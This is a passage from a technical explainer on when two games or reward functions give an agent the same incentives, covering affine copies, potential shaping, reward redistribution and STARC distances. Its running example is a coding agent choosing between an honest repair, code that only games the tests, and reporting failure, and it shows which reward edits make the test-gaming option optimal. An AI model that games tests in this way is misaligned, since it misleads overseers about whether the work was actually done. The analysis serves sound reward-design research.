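| Better-response equivalence | Which of any two strategies is better, under every belief |
| Best-response equivalence | Which strategies are best, under every belief |
| Same solution only | The best option for a single agent, or the Nash equilibria for several |

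Morris and Ui (2003), in *Best Response Equivalence*, define the three middle standards and work out how much they differ. They call strategic equivalence "VNM-equivalence", after von Neumann and Morgenstern. Other writers say that two strategically equivalent games are positive affine transformations of each other, or affine copies for short.

### Multiplying and shifting

Write s_i for player i's strategy, s_-i for the strategies of all the other players, and u_i(s) for player i's payoff when everyone's strategies together are s. Two games are strategically equivalent if, for every player i,

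u′_i(s) = a_i · u_i(s) + b_i(s_-i), with a_i > 0.

The multiplier a_i can differ between players but must be the same in every cell of one player's table. The added term b_i can depend on the other players' strategies but not on player i's own.

The proof that this preserves incentives is short. Hold the other players' behaviour fixed, whether or not they randomise, and compare two of player i's strategies, x and y. The added term has the same average under both, so it cancels from the difference in expected payoffs:

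U′_i(x) − U′_i(y) = a_i · [U_i(x) − U_i(y)].

Since a_i is positive, the two differences have the same sign, so player i's strategies, including randomised ones, rank in the same order in both games. The best responses are therefore the same, and so are the Nash equilibria, which depend only on the best responses.

In the coding example, honest repair, test-only code and reporting failure return 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If the developer doubles every reward and adds 1 per episode, they return 2.2, 1.8 and 1.4. This is an affine copy with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.

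A bonus or charge per step is different, because strategies can take different numbers of steps. In environment B, an attempt takes two steps and reporting failure takes one. If the developer charges 0.5 per step, the three options return −0.4, −0.6 and −0.3, and reporting failure becomes the best option. (Potential shaping, a way of adding rewards at each step without this problem, belongs to the comparison of reward functions.)

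Extra reward that depends only on chance doesn't change the agent's incentives. For example, a developer can give more reward whenever the environment randomly selects a hard bug, because the agent doesn't choose the bug.

With a second player, the added term can depend on that player's strategy, meaning its complete plan, without changing incentives, but it usually can't depend on what that player actually does. Suppose an agent always submits some code and gets an extra 0.1 whenever a learning judge inspects it. If the judge decides before seeing the code, the agent can't affect how often it gets the 0.1, so its incentives stay the same. If the judge inspects only submissions of more than 200 lines, the agent can get the extra reward by writing longer code.

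When one model trains on several environments, the multiplier has to be the same in all of them, which is easy to overlook. In the earlier half-and-half mixture of the original check and the weak one, test-only code was the best option, averaging 0.65 against 0.6 for honest repair. If the developer doubles the rewards only in episodes with the original check, honest repair becomes the best option, averaging 0.9 against 0.85 for test-only code. The new rewards are an affine transformation of the old ones within each version, but not across the mixture, because the multiplier is 2 in one version and 1 in the other.

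### Other changes to the rewards

Two further edits to the coding environment show how the looser standards come apart:

| Edit | Honest repair | Test-only code | Report failure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
| Double all rewards and add 1 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | Affine copy |
| Catch test-only code 45% of the time and pay 0.59 for reporting failure | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.59 | Same best option, other two swap places |
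| Pay 0.7 for reporting failure | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Different best option |

With returns of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.59, honest repair is still best, but only by 0.01. An agent whose repairs passed review 58% of the time instead of 60% would do better to report failure. In the original environment, honest repair stays the best option unless the agent's pass rate drops below 40%.

Raising the reward for reporting failure to 0.7 doesn't change the order of an episode's possible results. Being caught with test-only code is still the worst at −1, followed by a failed repair at 0, reporting failure at 0.7, and success at 1. But reporting failure is now the agent's best choice. Two environments can therefore have the same ranking of outcomes and still reward different behaviour, because the agent chooses between gambles, and the best gamble depends on how far apart the payoffs are as well as on their order.

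Clipping rewards can also change incentives. If the developer replaces every negative reward with zero, getting caught no longer carries a penalty, and test-only code returns 0.7, more than honest repair.

*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) covers games with at least two players and transformations in which a player's new payoff in a cell depends only on that player's old payoff in that cell. The rule can differ from cell to cell and doesn't have to be continuous, so clipping and rounding are included. The paper proves that any such transformation that preserves the Nash equilibria of every game also preserves the best responses in every game, and that only positive affine transformations preserve either one in every game.

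A small table contains the main idea of the proof. Suppose a player has two strategies, and an opponent picks the left or right column with equal probability:

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategy 1 | p | s |
| Strategy 2 | q | r |

Strategy 1 is at least as good as strategy 2 exactly when p − q ≥ r − s. A transformation can apply one function, f, to the payoffs in the left column and another, g, to those in the right. Both rows in a column need the same function, because otherwise the transformation would make one row better than the other in a game where every cell has the same payoff. To preserve best responses in every such table, f(p) − f(q) ≥ g(r) − g(s) must hold exactly when p − q ≥ r − s. Equal payoff differences must therefore stay equal, wherever they lie on the scale and whichever column they are in. The only increasing functions that do this are straight lines, and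 the lines for the two columns must have the same slope.

The theorem doesn't cover a single agent whose table already averages over chance. There, any increasing function of the expected returns preserves the best option. For example, squaring 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 gives 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. But developers usually transform each episode's reward before averaging, as when they clip rewards. Chance then plays the opponent's role, and again only a positive affine transformation preserves the best option whatever the probabilities are.

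### Games that agree without being affine copies

Tewolde's theorem is about rules that work in every game. Two particular games can have the same best responses without being affine copies. Tewolde and Conitzer, in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, the 2024 version of the work, reproduce a pair of payoff tables from a 1996 paper. In the following story for these tables, an agent chooses the length of its answer and a learning judge favours either detail or brevity. The agent's payoffs are:

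| Answer | Original: detail | Original: brevity | Revised: detail | Revised: brevity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Short | 0 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

In both versions, a long answer is best if the judge favours detail with probability 2/3 or more, a short answer is best if that probability is 1/3 or less, and a medium answer is best in between. But no single multiplier turns the payoff differences in the first version into those in the second. When the judge favours detail, the gap between long and medium is 2 in both versions, while the gap between medium and short is 4 in the first and 2 in the second.

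The match follows from a theorem by Morris and Ui. Outside a negligible set of degenerate games, two games have the same best responses exactly when two conditions hold for each player. The same pairs of strategies must be able to tie for best in both games, and for each of these pairs, the payoff gaps in one game must be a positive multiple of the gaps in the other. The multiple can vary from pair to pair. Here, long and medium answers can tie for best, and their gaps are the same in both versions. Medium and short answers can also tie for best, and the revision halves their gaps, from 4 and −2 to 2 and −1. Long and short answers never tie for best, so the theorem puts no direct condition on their gaps.

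Long and short answers can rank differently in the two versions. If the judge favours detail 52% of the time, a long answer has an expected payoff of 3.12 in both, while a short one has 2.88 in the original and 3.44 in the revision. This makes no difference to an optimal agent, which writes a medium answer for a payoff of 4. But an agent that never tries medium answers would do better with long ones in the original and short ones in the revision.

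Morris and Ui also describe a family of edits like this one. Suppose a player's strategies have a natural order, and under every belief the expected payoff rises to a single peak and then falls. The developer can then multiply the payoff difference between each pair of neighbouring strategies by a separate positive factor without changing any best response. Diminishing returns produce this shape, so it could arise in an environment that rewards effort or thoroughness.

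Better-response equivalence is a much stronger condition, since it would also require long and short answers to rank the same way in both environments under every belief. Morris and Ui show that, again apart from degenerate games, it is the same as strategic equivalence unless one strategy strictly dominates another, that is, does better whatever the other players do. When a strategy is dominated, payoff differences can change more freely. Suppose honest repair beats test-only code by 0.2 when a learning judge is lenient and by 0.4 when it is strict. The developer could change these gaps to 0.9 and 0.1, and honest repair would still be better under every belief.

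The comparisons so far have been between pure strategies. Better-response equivalence becomes even stricter if randomised strategies must also be ranked the same way in both games. Best-response equivalence doesn't change, because a randomised strategy is a best response only if every pure strategy it uses is one.

Agreement on the equilibria alone is weaker than all of this. Tewolde and Conitzer illustrate it with a prisoner's dilemma and a similar game called the Quality game. Suppose an agent does careful or careless work, and a judge accepts or rejects it without being able to tell which it is. Each cell lists the agent's payoff and then the judge's:

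| | Accept | Reject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful work | 2, 2 | 0, 3 in the prisoner's dilemma; 0, 1 in the Quality game |
| Careless work | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both games have one equilibrium, in which the agent is careless and the judge rejects the work. But if the agent were careful, the judge would do best to reject its work in the prisoner's dilemma and accept it in the Quality game. If the developer later adds 1.5 to the agent's payoff for careful work, being careful becomes better for the agent whatever the judge does. This fix works only in the Quality game, because the judge will still reject the work in the prisoner's dilemma.

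The looser standards can also be harder to check. A developer can check whether two games are affine copies by solving linear equations. Deciding whether they have the same best responses is still manageable with two players, but Tewolde and Conitzer prove that it is co-NP-hard with three or more, so no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Part of the difficulty is identifying strategies that are never a best response. Lowering the payoffs of such a strategy doesn't change the best responses, but confirming that it is never one can require searching through all the ways the other players might randomise.

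### Payoff levels

Strategic equivalence says nothing about how well the players do. Suppose two agents share an environment, and each can cooperate or defect. The table gives one agent's payoffs, and the other agent's are the mirror image:

| | Original: other cooperates | Original: other defects | With bonus: other cooperates | With bonus: other defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
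| Defect | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The original game is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is better by 2 if the other agent cooperates and by 1 if it defects, so both defect and get 1 each, although mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each. The developer then adds 3 to each agent's payoff whenever the other agent defects. This bonus doesn't depend on the agent's own choice, so defecting is still better by 2 and by 1, and the new game is strategically equivalent to the old one and gives the same incentives. But mutual defection now gives each agent 4, while mutual cooperation still gives 3, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

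*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) calls such payoff terms nonstrategic and notes that games that differ only in these terms can differ in efficiency. A developer therefore can't judge from average returns alone which of two strategically equivalent environments produces better behaviour. Here the average return rises from 1 to 4, but both agents still defect.

The equivalence also assumes that players maximise expected payoff. It can fail for a player who picks the single option with the highest guaranteed payoff. Suppose a cautious option pays 2 whatever the other player does, and a risky option pays 4 or 0. This player picks the cautious option. If the developer adds 3 to both payoffs in the column where the risky option pays 0, the cautious option pays 2 or 5 and the risky one pays 4 or 3. Best responses are unchanged, but the player now picks the risky option because it guarantees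 3 rather than 2.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) take this further in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, using a definition of strategic equivalence that fixes the multiplier at 1. They study maximin strategies, which maximise a player's guaranteed payoff and may be randomised. For any Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, they construct a strategically equivalent game in which that equilibrium gives the same payoffs as before, but both players do at least as well if they play maximin strategies instead.

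### Checking two payoff tables

To check strategic equivalence for a single agent, the developer picks two strategies that have different returns and that the edit shouldn't have affected. The developer uses their old and new returns to solve for *a* and *b* in the equation new return = *a* × old return + *b*, then uses the equation to predict the new return of every other strategy. The residual is the actual new return minus the prediction. If *a* is positive and every residual is zero, the new environment is an affine copy of the old one.

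For example, the edit that raises the reward for reporting failure from 0.2 to 0.7 leaves the returns for honest repair and test-only code at 0.6 and 0.4, so *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The predicted return for reporting failure is therefore 0.2, and the residual is 0.5, the size of the edit. If the developer had solved for *a* using test-only code and reporting failure, *a* would have been −1.5. A negative *a* also proves that the environments aren't equivalent, but it doesn't show where the edit was. The check needs at least three strategies to be informative, because a straight line with positive slope fits any two returns that keep their order.

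When there are other players, *b* can take a different value in every column. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* describes a way to remove it, which is to subtract from each payoff the average of its column, taken over the player's own strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, both the original table and the one with the bonus become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | −1 | −0.5 |
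| Defect | 1 | 0.5 |

If two games are strategically equivalent, a single positive multiplier for each player turns one adjusted table into the other. Large residuals rule out strategic equivalence but not the looser standards. In the answer-length example, no multiplier makes all the residuals zero, yet the best responses are identical. When the residuals are large, the developer should compare the payoff gaps in the two games for each pair of strategies that can tie for best.

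In practice, developers often estimate payoffs from a limited number of episodes, so small residuals are to be expected even when the environments are equivalent. A simple bound limits how much they can matter. An ε-equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. Suppose every payoff in one game differs from the matching payoff in the other by at most *e*. Expected payoffs then also differ by at most *e*, because they are averages of these payoffs. Let σ be an equilibrium of the original game, and let player i switch to some other strategy x while the others keep to σ. Then

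U′_i(x) ≤ U_i(x) + e ≤ U_i(σ) + e ≤ U′_i(σ) + 2e.

The middle step holds because σ is an equilibrium of the original game, and the other two use the limit on the payoff differences. No player can gain more than 2*e* by switching, so an equilibrium of one game is a 2*e*-equilibrium of the other. For a single agent, the best strategy in one environment, when used in the other, scores at most 2*e* below the best strategy there. The 2*e* bound can't be tighter in general. If two options tie, and the edit raises one by *e* and lowers the other by *e*, an agent that stays with the lowered option gets exactly 2*e* less than the other option would give.

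By the same reasoning, an option that leads by more than 2*e* stays best if no return changes by more than *e*. In the original coding environment, honest repair leads by 0.2, so it stays best as long as every return changes by less than 0.1. In the version with returns of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.59, the lead is only 0.01, so changes of just over 0.005 can make reporting failure the best option. A small change in payoffs can therefore completely change the optimal behaviour, even though the agent would lose very little by keeping its old strategy.

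The bound works best when applied after fitting *a* and *b*, with *e* as the largest residual. The proof still works because multiplying and shifting preserve the equilibria, and 2*e* is then in the units of the new game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the raw payoffs differ by as much as 3, which gives a useless bound of 6, but the residuals are all zero.

The bound applies to the return of a whole episode, so small errors at each step can add up. If the reward is off by up to 0.01 at each of 50 undiscounted steps, the return can be off by up to 0.5. The bound is then 1, more than twice the gap between the best and worst options in the original coding environment.

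## Comparing reward functions without listing every policy

Developers often change only an environment's reward function. They can then compare the old and new reward functions directly instead of building payoff tables. With 20 states and three actions, each reward function has at most 20 × 3 × 20 = 1,200 numbers, while a payoff table would need about 3.5 billion rows.

Researchers usually state these comparisons for Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning. An MDP has states, actions, a distribution over starting states, dynamics, a reward function and a discount γ. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ is R(s, a, s′). The agent sees the state, and its policy gives a probability for each action there. For a language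 model, the state can be the whole transcript so far, and hidden facts such as the reviewer's identity affect the probability of each next state.

Environment B from the coding example has three states: start, attempting and finished. In this section its discount is 0.9, so honest repair returns 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, test-only code returns 0.36 and reporting failure returns 0.2.

### Potential shaping

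Developers often add rewards for progress, because an agent rewarded only at the end of a long task learns slowly. The added rewards can lead the agent away from the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent on a bicycle got extra reward for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles and collect that reward repeatedly instead of reaching the goal.

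Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add such rewards safely. The developer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays it back when it leaves. Over a three-step episode, the added rewards sum to

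[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so after T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has potential zero, or if the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping then changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount.

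Suppose the developer of environment B sets Φ to 0.5 at the start, 1 while attempting and 0 when finished:

| Action | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempt the bug | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Report failure | 0.2 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Honest repair | 0.6 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.4 |
| Test-only code | 0.4 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.6 |

After shaping, the returns are 0.04 for honest repair, −0.14 for test-only code and −0.3 for reporting failure. Each is exactly 0.5 lower than before, although the rewards look quite different and honest repair now carries a penalty.

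The derivation doesn't use the dynamics, so potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can make a suboptimal policy optimal under some dynamics. A developer who knows more about the environment or the learner has other options. For example, Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 method that uses the learner's own value estimates to correct an exploration bonus so that suboptimal actions stay suboptimal.

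### Where shaping goes wrong

The final state needs a potential of zero. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, shaping subtracts each state's potential on the next transition, and a finished episode has no next transition. If the developer gives the finished state in B a potential of 5, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) is 4.5 after one step and 4.05 after two. Ignoring the −Φ(s₀) term that all options share, the return is now 4.7 for reporting failure and 4.59 for honest repair, so the best option has changed.

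If episodes can end in several states, the leftover term can also reward the wrong ending, a problem that *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes. For example, a judge might score finished code by how complete it looks, giving 1 to test-only code and 0.7 to an honest repair. If the developer uses those scores as final potentials, the return is 0.36 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.17 for test-only code and 0.54 + 0.81 × 0.7 = 1.107 for an honest repair.

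The shaping term must also use the environment's discount. Suppose the agent in B can wait in the attempting state for no reward, and the developer adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead of 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Starting an attempt then adds 0.5, and waiting adds nothing. An agent that waits forever gets 0.5, while one that repairs honestly gets 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.6 − 1) = 0.14. With the correct formula, each step of waiting subtracts 0.1, and an agent that waits forever gets −0.5, which is its original return of zero minus Φ(s₀).

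Time limits cause the same problem as final states, because the episode can stop in any state. Suppose the environment uses the correct formula, gives the attempting state a potential of 2, and stops after ten steps. An agent that starts an attempt and then waits keeps a leftover of 0.9¹⁰ × 2, about 0.70. Its return is about 0.20, compared with 0.04 for honest repair. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to set the potential to zero at the last step of every episode, whatever state the agent is in.

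Potentials can change during training, for example when a developer updates the model that estimates progress. Bahrpeyma cites a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that covers this case. The reward for each transition must subtract the old state's potential, computed when the agent leaves it, and add the new state's potential, computed when the agent arrives. The theorem's guarantee fails if the developer later reuses stored transitions and recomputes only the arrival potential.

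### Shaping with language models

Language models can estimate progress on tasks that are hard to score by formula. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose using these estimates as potentials for a separate reinforcement learning agent. The language model splits a task into subgoals and scores how close each state is to the current one. They argue that even badly wrong scores can only slow learning, and contrast this with systems in which a language model writes the reward code.

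This is right for a fixed subgoal, but when the subgoal changes, the scores in their formula don't cancel. One step adds the arrival state's score against the old subgoal, and the next subtracts that state's score against the new one. If a completed subgoal scores 1 and the next one starts at 0, the agent keeps a discounted bonus for every subgoal it completes. The shaped reward could therefore favour unnecessary work. In a test of Qwen-2.5:14b as the planner on 20 small grid-world tasks, plans had an average of eight subgoals, of which 5.3 matched nothing in the reference plan. Scoring each arrival state against the new subgoal would fix the formula.

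The numerical check has only three states and no changing subgoals, but it shows the final-state problem. With every potential set to 1, the best return falls from 0.9 to 0.71. Under the theorem, it should fall by 1, to −0.1. The difference is the final state's discounted potential, 0.9² = 0.81. The best policy stayed the same in all four tests, but this was partly luck. If every potential were −3, finishing the task would return 1.47 and any policy that never finishes would return at least 2, so the best policy would change.

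Another common change in language-model training is to spread one final score over the tokens of a response. Without discounting, this is potential shaping if the reward at each token depends only on the transcript, although Bahrpeyma treats it as separate from shaping because it redistributes reward instead of adding any. The potential of an unfinished transcript is the reward the model has received so far, and the last token's reward is the final score minus that amount. Spreading the score therefore doesn't change the policy ordering, as long as the total for each response stays the same.

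### Redistribution, scaling and the exact results

Potential shaping is one of three changes to a reward function that always preserve the policy ordering. Positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number, is another. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define the third, S′-redistribution. It changes the rewards for different next states but keeps the expected reward of each action in each state:

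E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)],

where the average is over the next state S′.

For example, an honest repair passes review with probability 0.6 and gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The developer could change the rewards to 0.5 for a pass and 0.75 for a failure without changing the expected reward, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 is also 0.6. If the agent can't influence the result once it has chosen to repair honestly, its incentives are the same as before, even though failing now gets a higher reward than passing. Redistribution also allows any reward for transitions that never happen.

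Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions give the same policy ordering in an MDP if and only if a combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. The theorem covers finite MDPs in which the agent can reach every state.

In an environment that never ends, adding a constant c to the reward at every step is potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In an episodic environment, the final state's potential must be zero, so Φ can't have this value everywhere, and adding c can change which policy is best. That is why a penalty of 0.5 per step made reporting failure the best option in the earlier example.

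The "if" half of the theorem also holds for an agent that sees only part of the state, provided the shaping conditions are met, because the three changes shift and scale the returns of all policies in the same way. The "only if" half can fail because an agent that can't tell some states apart has fewer policies, so more reward functions give the same ranking of them.

Skalse and colleagues also worked out the changes that preserve less or more than the policy ordering:

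| What stays the same | Allowed changes |
| --- | --- |
| Boltzmann and maximum-entropy policies | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Policy ordering | Potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling |
| Optimal policies | Any optimality-preserving transformation |

An optimality-preserving transformation starts with a new value ψ(s) for every state, which the developer can choose freely. The new reward then has to satisfy

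E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under the old reward. The other actions can be worse by any amount, so they can swap places, as test-only code and reporting failure did in an earlier example.

Boltzmann policies choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(A(s, a)/β), where A(s, a) is the action's value minus the best action's value, and a higher β makes the choice more random. Maximum-entropy policies maximise the return plus a bonus for randomness, which is much like the penalty for drifting from a starting model. Scaling the reward changes both kinds of policy. With β = 0.2, a Boltzmann agent attempting the bug picks honest repair 73% of the time. If the developer doubles the rewards, this rises to 88%. To keep the same policy after rescaling the reward, the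 developer has to rescale β too.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a person's choices between lotteries determine their utilities up to a positive affine transformation. Another theorem by Skalse and colleagues applies this result to lotteries over whole episodes, with the return as the utility. Two reward functions rank all such lotteries identically if and only if, on the transitions the agent can reach, they differ only by positive scaling and by potential shaping with the same potential k at every starting state. Together these changes are a positive affine transformation of the return, because scaling multiplies it by a positive constant and shaping subtracts k.

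Redistribution isn't on this list because a lottery can assign any odds to a pass and a failure, while the environment fixes the odds for a policy. With the rewards of 0.5 and 0.75, the highest-scoring honest repairs are the ones that fail review. A developer who judged the environment by its best-scoring transcripts would conclude that it rewards failure, even though the ranking of policies hasn't changed.

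### Measuring the distance from equivalence

Most pairs of reward functions aren't exactly equivalent, so it helps to measure how far apart they are. Subtracting one from the other is a poor measure. Multiplying a reward function by 100 changes its values a lot but leaves its ranking of policies the same, while a reward function with tiny values is numerically close to its negative, which reverses the ranking.

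*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison; Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of distances between reward functions that can be calculated in three steps without listing every policy.

The first step, canonicalisation, removes the effects of shaping and redistribution. One way to do this is to fix any policy, compute its expected return V(s) from each state, and replace every reward with the average of

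R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

over the next state. The result is how much better or worse an action is than the fixed policy's average in that state. In environment B, a policy that chooses evenly has V = 0.5 in the attempting state. At the start, attempting is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and reporting failure 0.2, so V = 0.325. The canonical rewards are therefore +0.125 for attempting, −0.125 for reporting failure, +0.1 for honest repair and −0.1 for test-only code. The shaped rewards in the earlier table give the same four numbers.

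The second step removes scale by dividing the canonical rewards by their overall size. With the usual Euclidean norm, the size here is √(2 × 0.125² + 2 × 0.1²), about 0.226, and the four numbers become 0.552, −0.552, 0.442 and −0.442. The last step measures the distance between the two standardised rewards. The table below halves the Euclidean distance so that it runs from 0 for the same policy ordering to 1 for the reverse. It also gives the worst-case loss, explained below, as a share of the original reward's range from the best policy to the worst:

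| Edit to environment B | Distance | Worst-case loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apply the potential above, or double all rewards | 0 | 0% |
| Raise the reward for reporting failure to 0.3 | 0.13 | 22% |
| Swap the rewards for honest repair and test-only code | 0.62 | 78% |
| Raise the reward for reporting failure to 0.7 | 0.78 | 100% |

The worst-case loss is the largest drop in original return that an agent can cause by switching policies without lowering its return under the edited reward. For example, when reporting failure earns a reward of 0.7, an agent can switch from honest repair, the best policy under the original reward, to reporting failure, the worst.

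Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances bound this loss from both sides. For some constant U that depends on the environment and the metric but not on the rewards,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). There is also a positive constant L such that some pair of policies loses at least L times the same quantity. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, and a large distance guarantees that a large loss is possible. The theorem doesn't guarantee that U is small, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't mean a loss of at most 10%. In the table, the loss is between 1.2 and 1.8 times the distance.

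Two older measures, EPIC (Gleave et al., 2020) and DARD (Wulfe et al., 2022), remove potential shaping but not redistribution. The STARC researchers tested how well 223 measures correlated with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions on random MDPs with 32 states and four actions. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the canonicalisation above. Using sums of absolute values instead of Euclidean norms raised the STARC figure to 0.873. The choice of norms mattered much more for EPIC's canonicalisation, whose correlation fell to 0.052 with one combination.

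In larger environments, developers have to estimate the distance from samples, and noise inflates it. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with four others, without halving the distances:

| Other reward | Estimated distance |
| --- | --- |
| True reward plus potential shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
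| Negated true reward | 1.71 |

The distances are in the right order, but the first should be 0 and the last should be 2. A developer can calibrate the estimate by also measuring the distance between the original reward and a shaped copy of it. If the edited reward is no farther from the original than that copy is, the test hasn't found a difference.

EPIC's one advantage over STARC is that it doesn't depend on the dynamics. It averages over states and actions from distributions that the developer chooses, so it works even if the developer can't run the environment. A small EPIC distance also limits the loss under all dynamics with the same states and actions. But that limit is proportional to the overall size of the rewards, which can be much larger than the gap between the best and worst policies, so a loss within the limit can still be most of what the agent could have earned.

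### When the dynamics or discount change

Two reward functions that are equivalent in a training environment may stop being equivalent when the environment changes. Potential shaping and positive scaling preserve the policy ordering under any dynamics, but whether redistributing reward across next states preserves it depends on the probabilities of those states.

Suppose a developer sets the reward for an honest repair to 0.2 if it passes and 1.2 if it fails. At a pass rate of 0.6, the average reward is still 0.6. If a clearer bug report then raises the pass rate to 0.9, honest repair averages 0.9 under the original reward but 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.3 under the new one. Test-only code still averages 0.4, so it becomes the best option under the new reward.

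Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general version of this for any reward function and any two sets of dynamics. The developer can choose any expected reward under the second set for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ between the two. Some redistribution of the original reward then produces exactly those values while remaining equivalent to the original under the first set. Equivalence under the first set therefore guarantees nothing about the expected rewards of those actions under the second.

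How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the rewards. To lower the expected reward for honest repair to 0.3 when the pass rate rises only from 0.60 to 0.61, the developer would have to set the reward at −11.4 for a pass and 18.6 for a failure. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a change of one percentage point in the pass rate can move the expected reward by at most 0.01. The problem disappears when the reward depends only on the state and action, because redistribution then can't change anything.

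Changing the discount can also break potential shaping, as in the waiting example. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how errors about the discount or dynamics affect inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. Their proofs use pairs of reward functions that are equivalent under one discount but far apart under another, however close the two discounts are. The same is true for dynamics. The distances reach at least 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, where the two rewards are nearly unrelated. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has matching results for the weaker requirement that two rewards have the same optimal policies.

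These are worst cases, and small changes produce them only when the potentials or rewards are extreme. Still, a developer who expects to adjust the environment should record how the two rewards differ. If they differ only by scaling and potential shaping, they stay equivalent when the dynamics change, and a change to the discount only requires recomputing the shaping term. If the difference includes redistribution, the developer should repeat the comparison after every change to the dynamics.

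### Matching environments with different states

So far, both environments have had the same states. If they don't, the developer first has to work out which states correspond. A bisimulation does this by grouping states. States can share a group if each action has the same expected reward in all of them and the same probability of leading to each group.

Suppose a new version of environment B gives the buggy file one of 50 random names. It has 101 states: 50 start states, 50 attempting states and one finished state. If the name doesn't affect the rewards or the dynamics, we can group all the start states together and all the attempting states together, which gives the original three-state version. An optimal policy for that version is also optimal in the larger one if the agent ignores the name. The larger version has more policies, because the agent can act differently for different names,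 but randomised policies in the three-state version can achieve all the same returns. If the agent can tell from some names that the reviewer is lax, test-only code gets more reward in those states, so they need a separate group.

Bisimulation requires an action to mean the same thing in every state. An MDP homomorphism removes this requirement by matching actions as well as states, with a separate action matching for each state. If honest repair is the first menu option for half the file names and the second for the rest, a homomorphism can still match honest repair with honest repair. Matched actions must have the same expected rewards and lead to matching states with the same probabilities. An optimal policy for the smaller environment again carries over to the larger one.

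Both methods compare rewards step by step, so potential shaping can make them miss a match. If the developer had shaped the rewards in only one version, the raw rewards would differ even though the incentives were the same. Comparing the canonical rewards avoids this problem, provided the fixed policy acts the same way in states that might match.

If the transitions match exactly but the rewards differ by up to *e* per step, the returns of matching policies differ by at most *e*/(1 − γ). With *e* = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the difference is at most 0.1, which can go directly into the bound for payoff tables.

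Neither method can match environments A and B, because reaching an honest repair takes one step in A and two in B. Coalescing the decisions in the game tree removes that difference, and the developer can then account for the discount from the extra step separately.

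## Environments in which several agents learn

When only one agent learns, the environment alone determines which policies are best, but when several learn at once, each agent's best policy also depends on what the others do, which keeps changing as they learn. This happens in negotiation, in self-play, where a model trains against copies of itself, and in debate, where two models argue for opposite answers before a judge that may also be in training. Two such environments give the same incentives only if every agent has the same incentives in both, whatever the other agents might learn to do.

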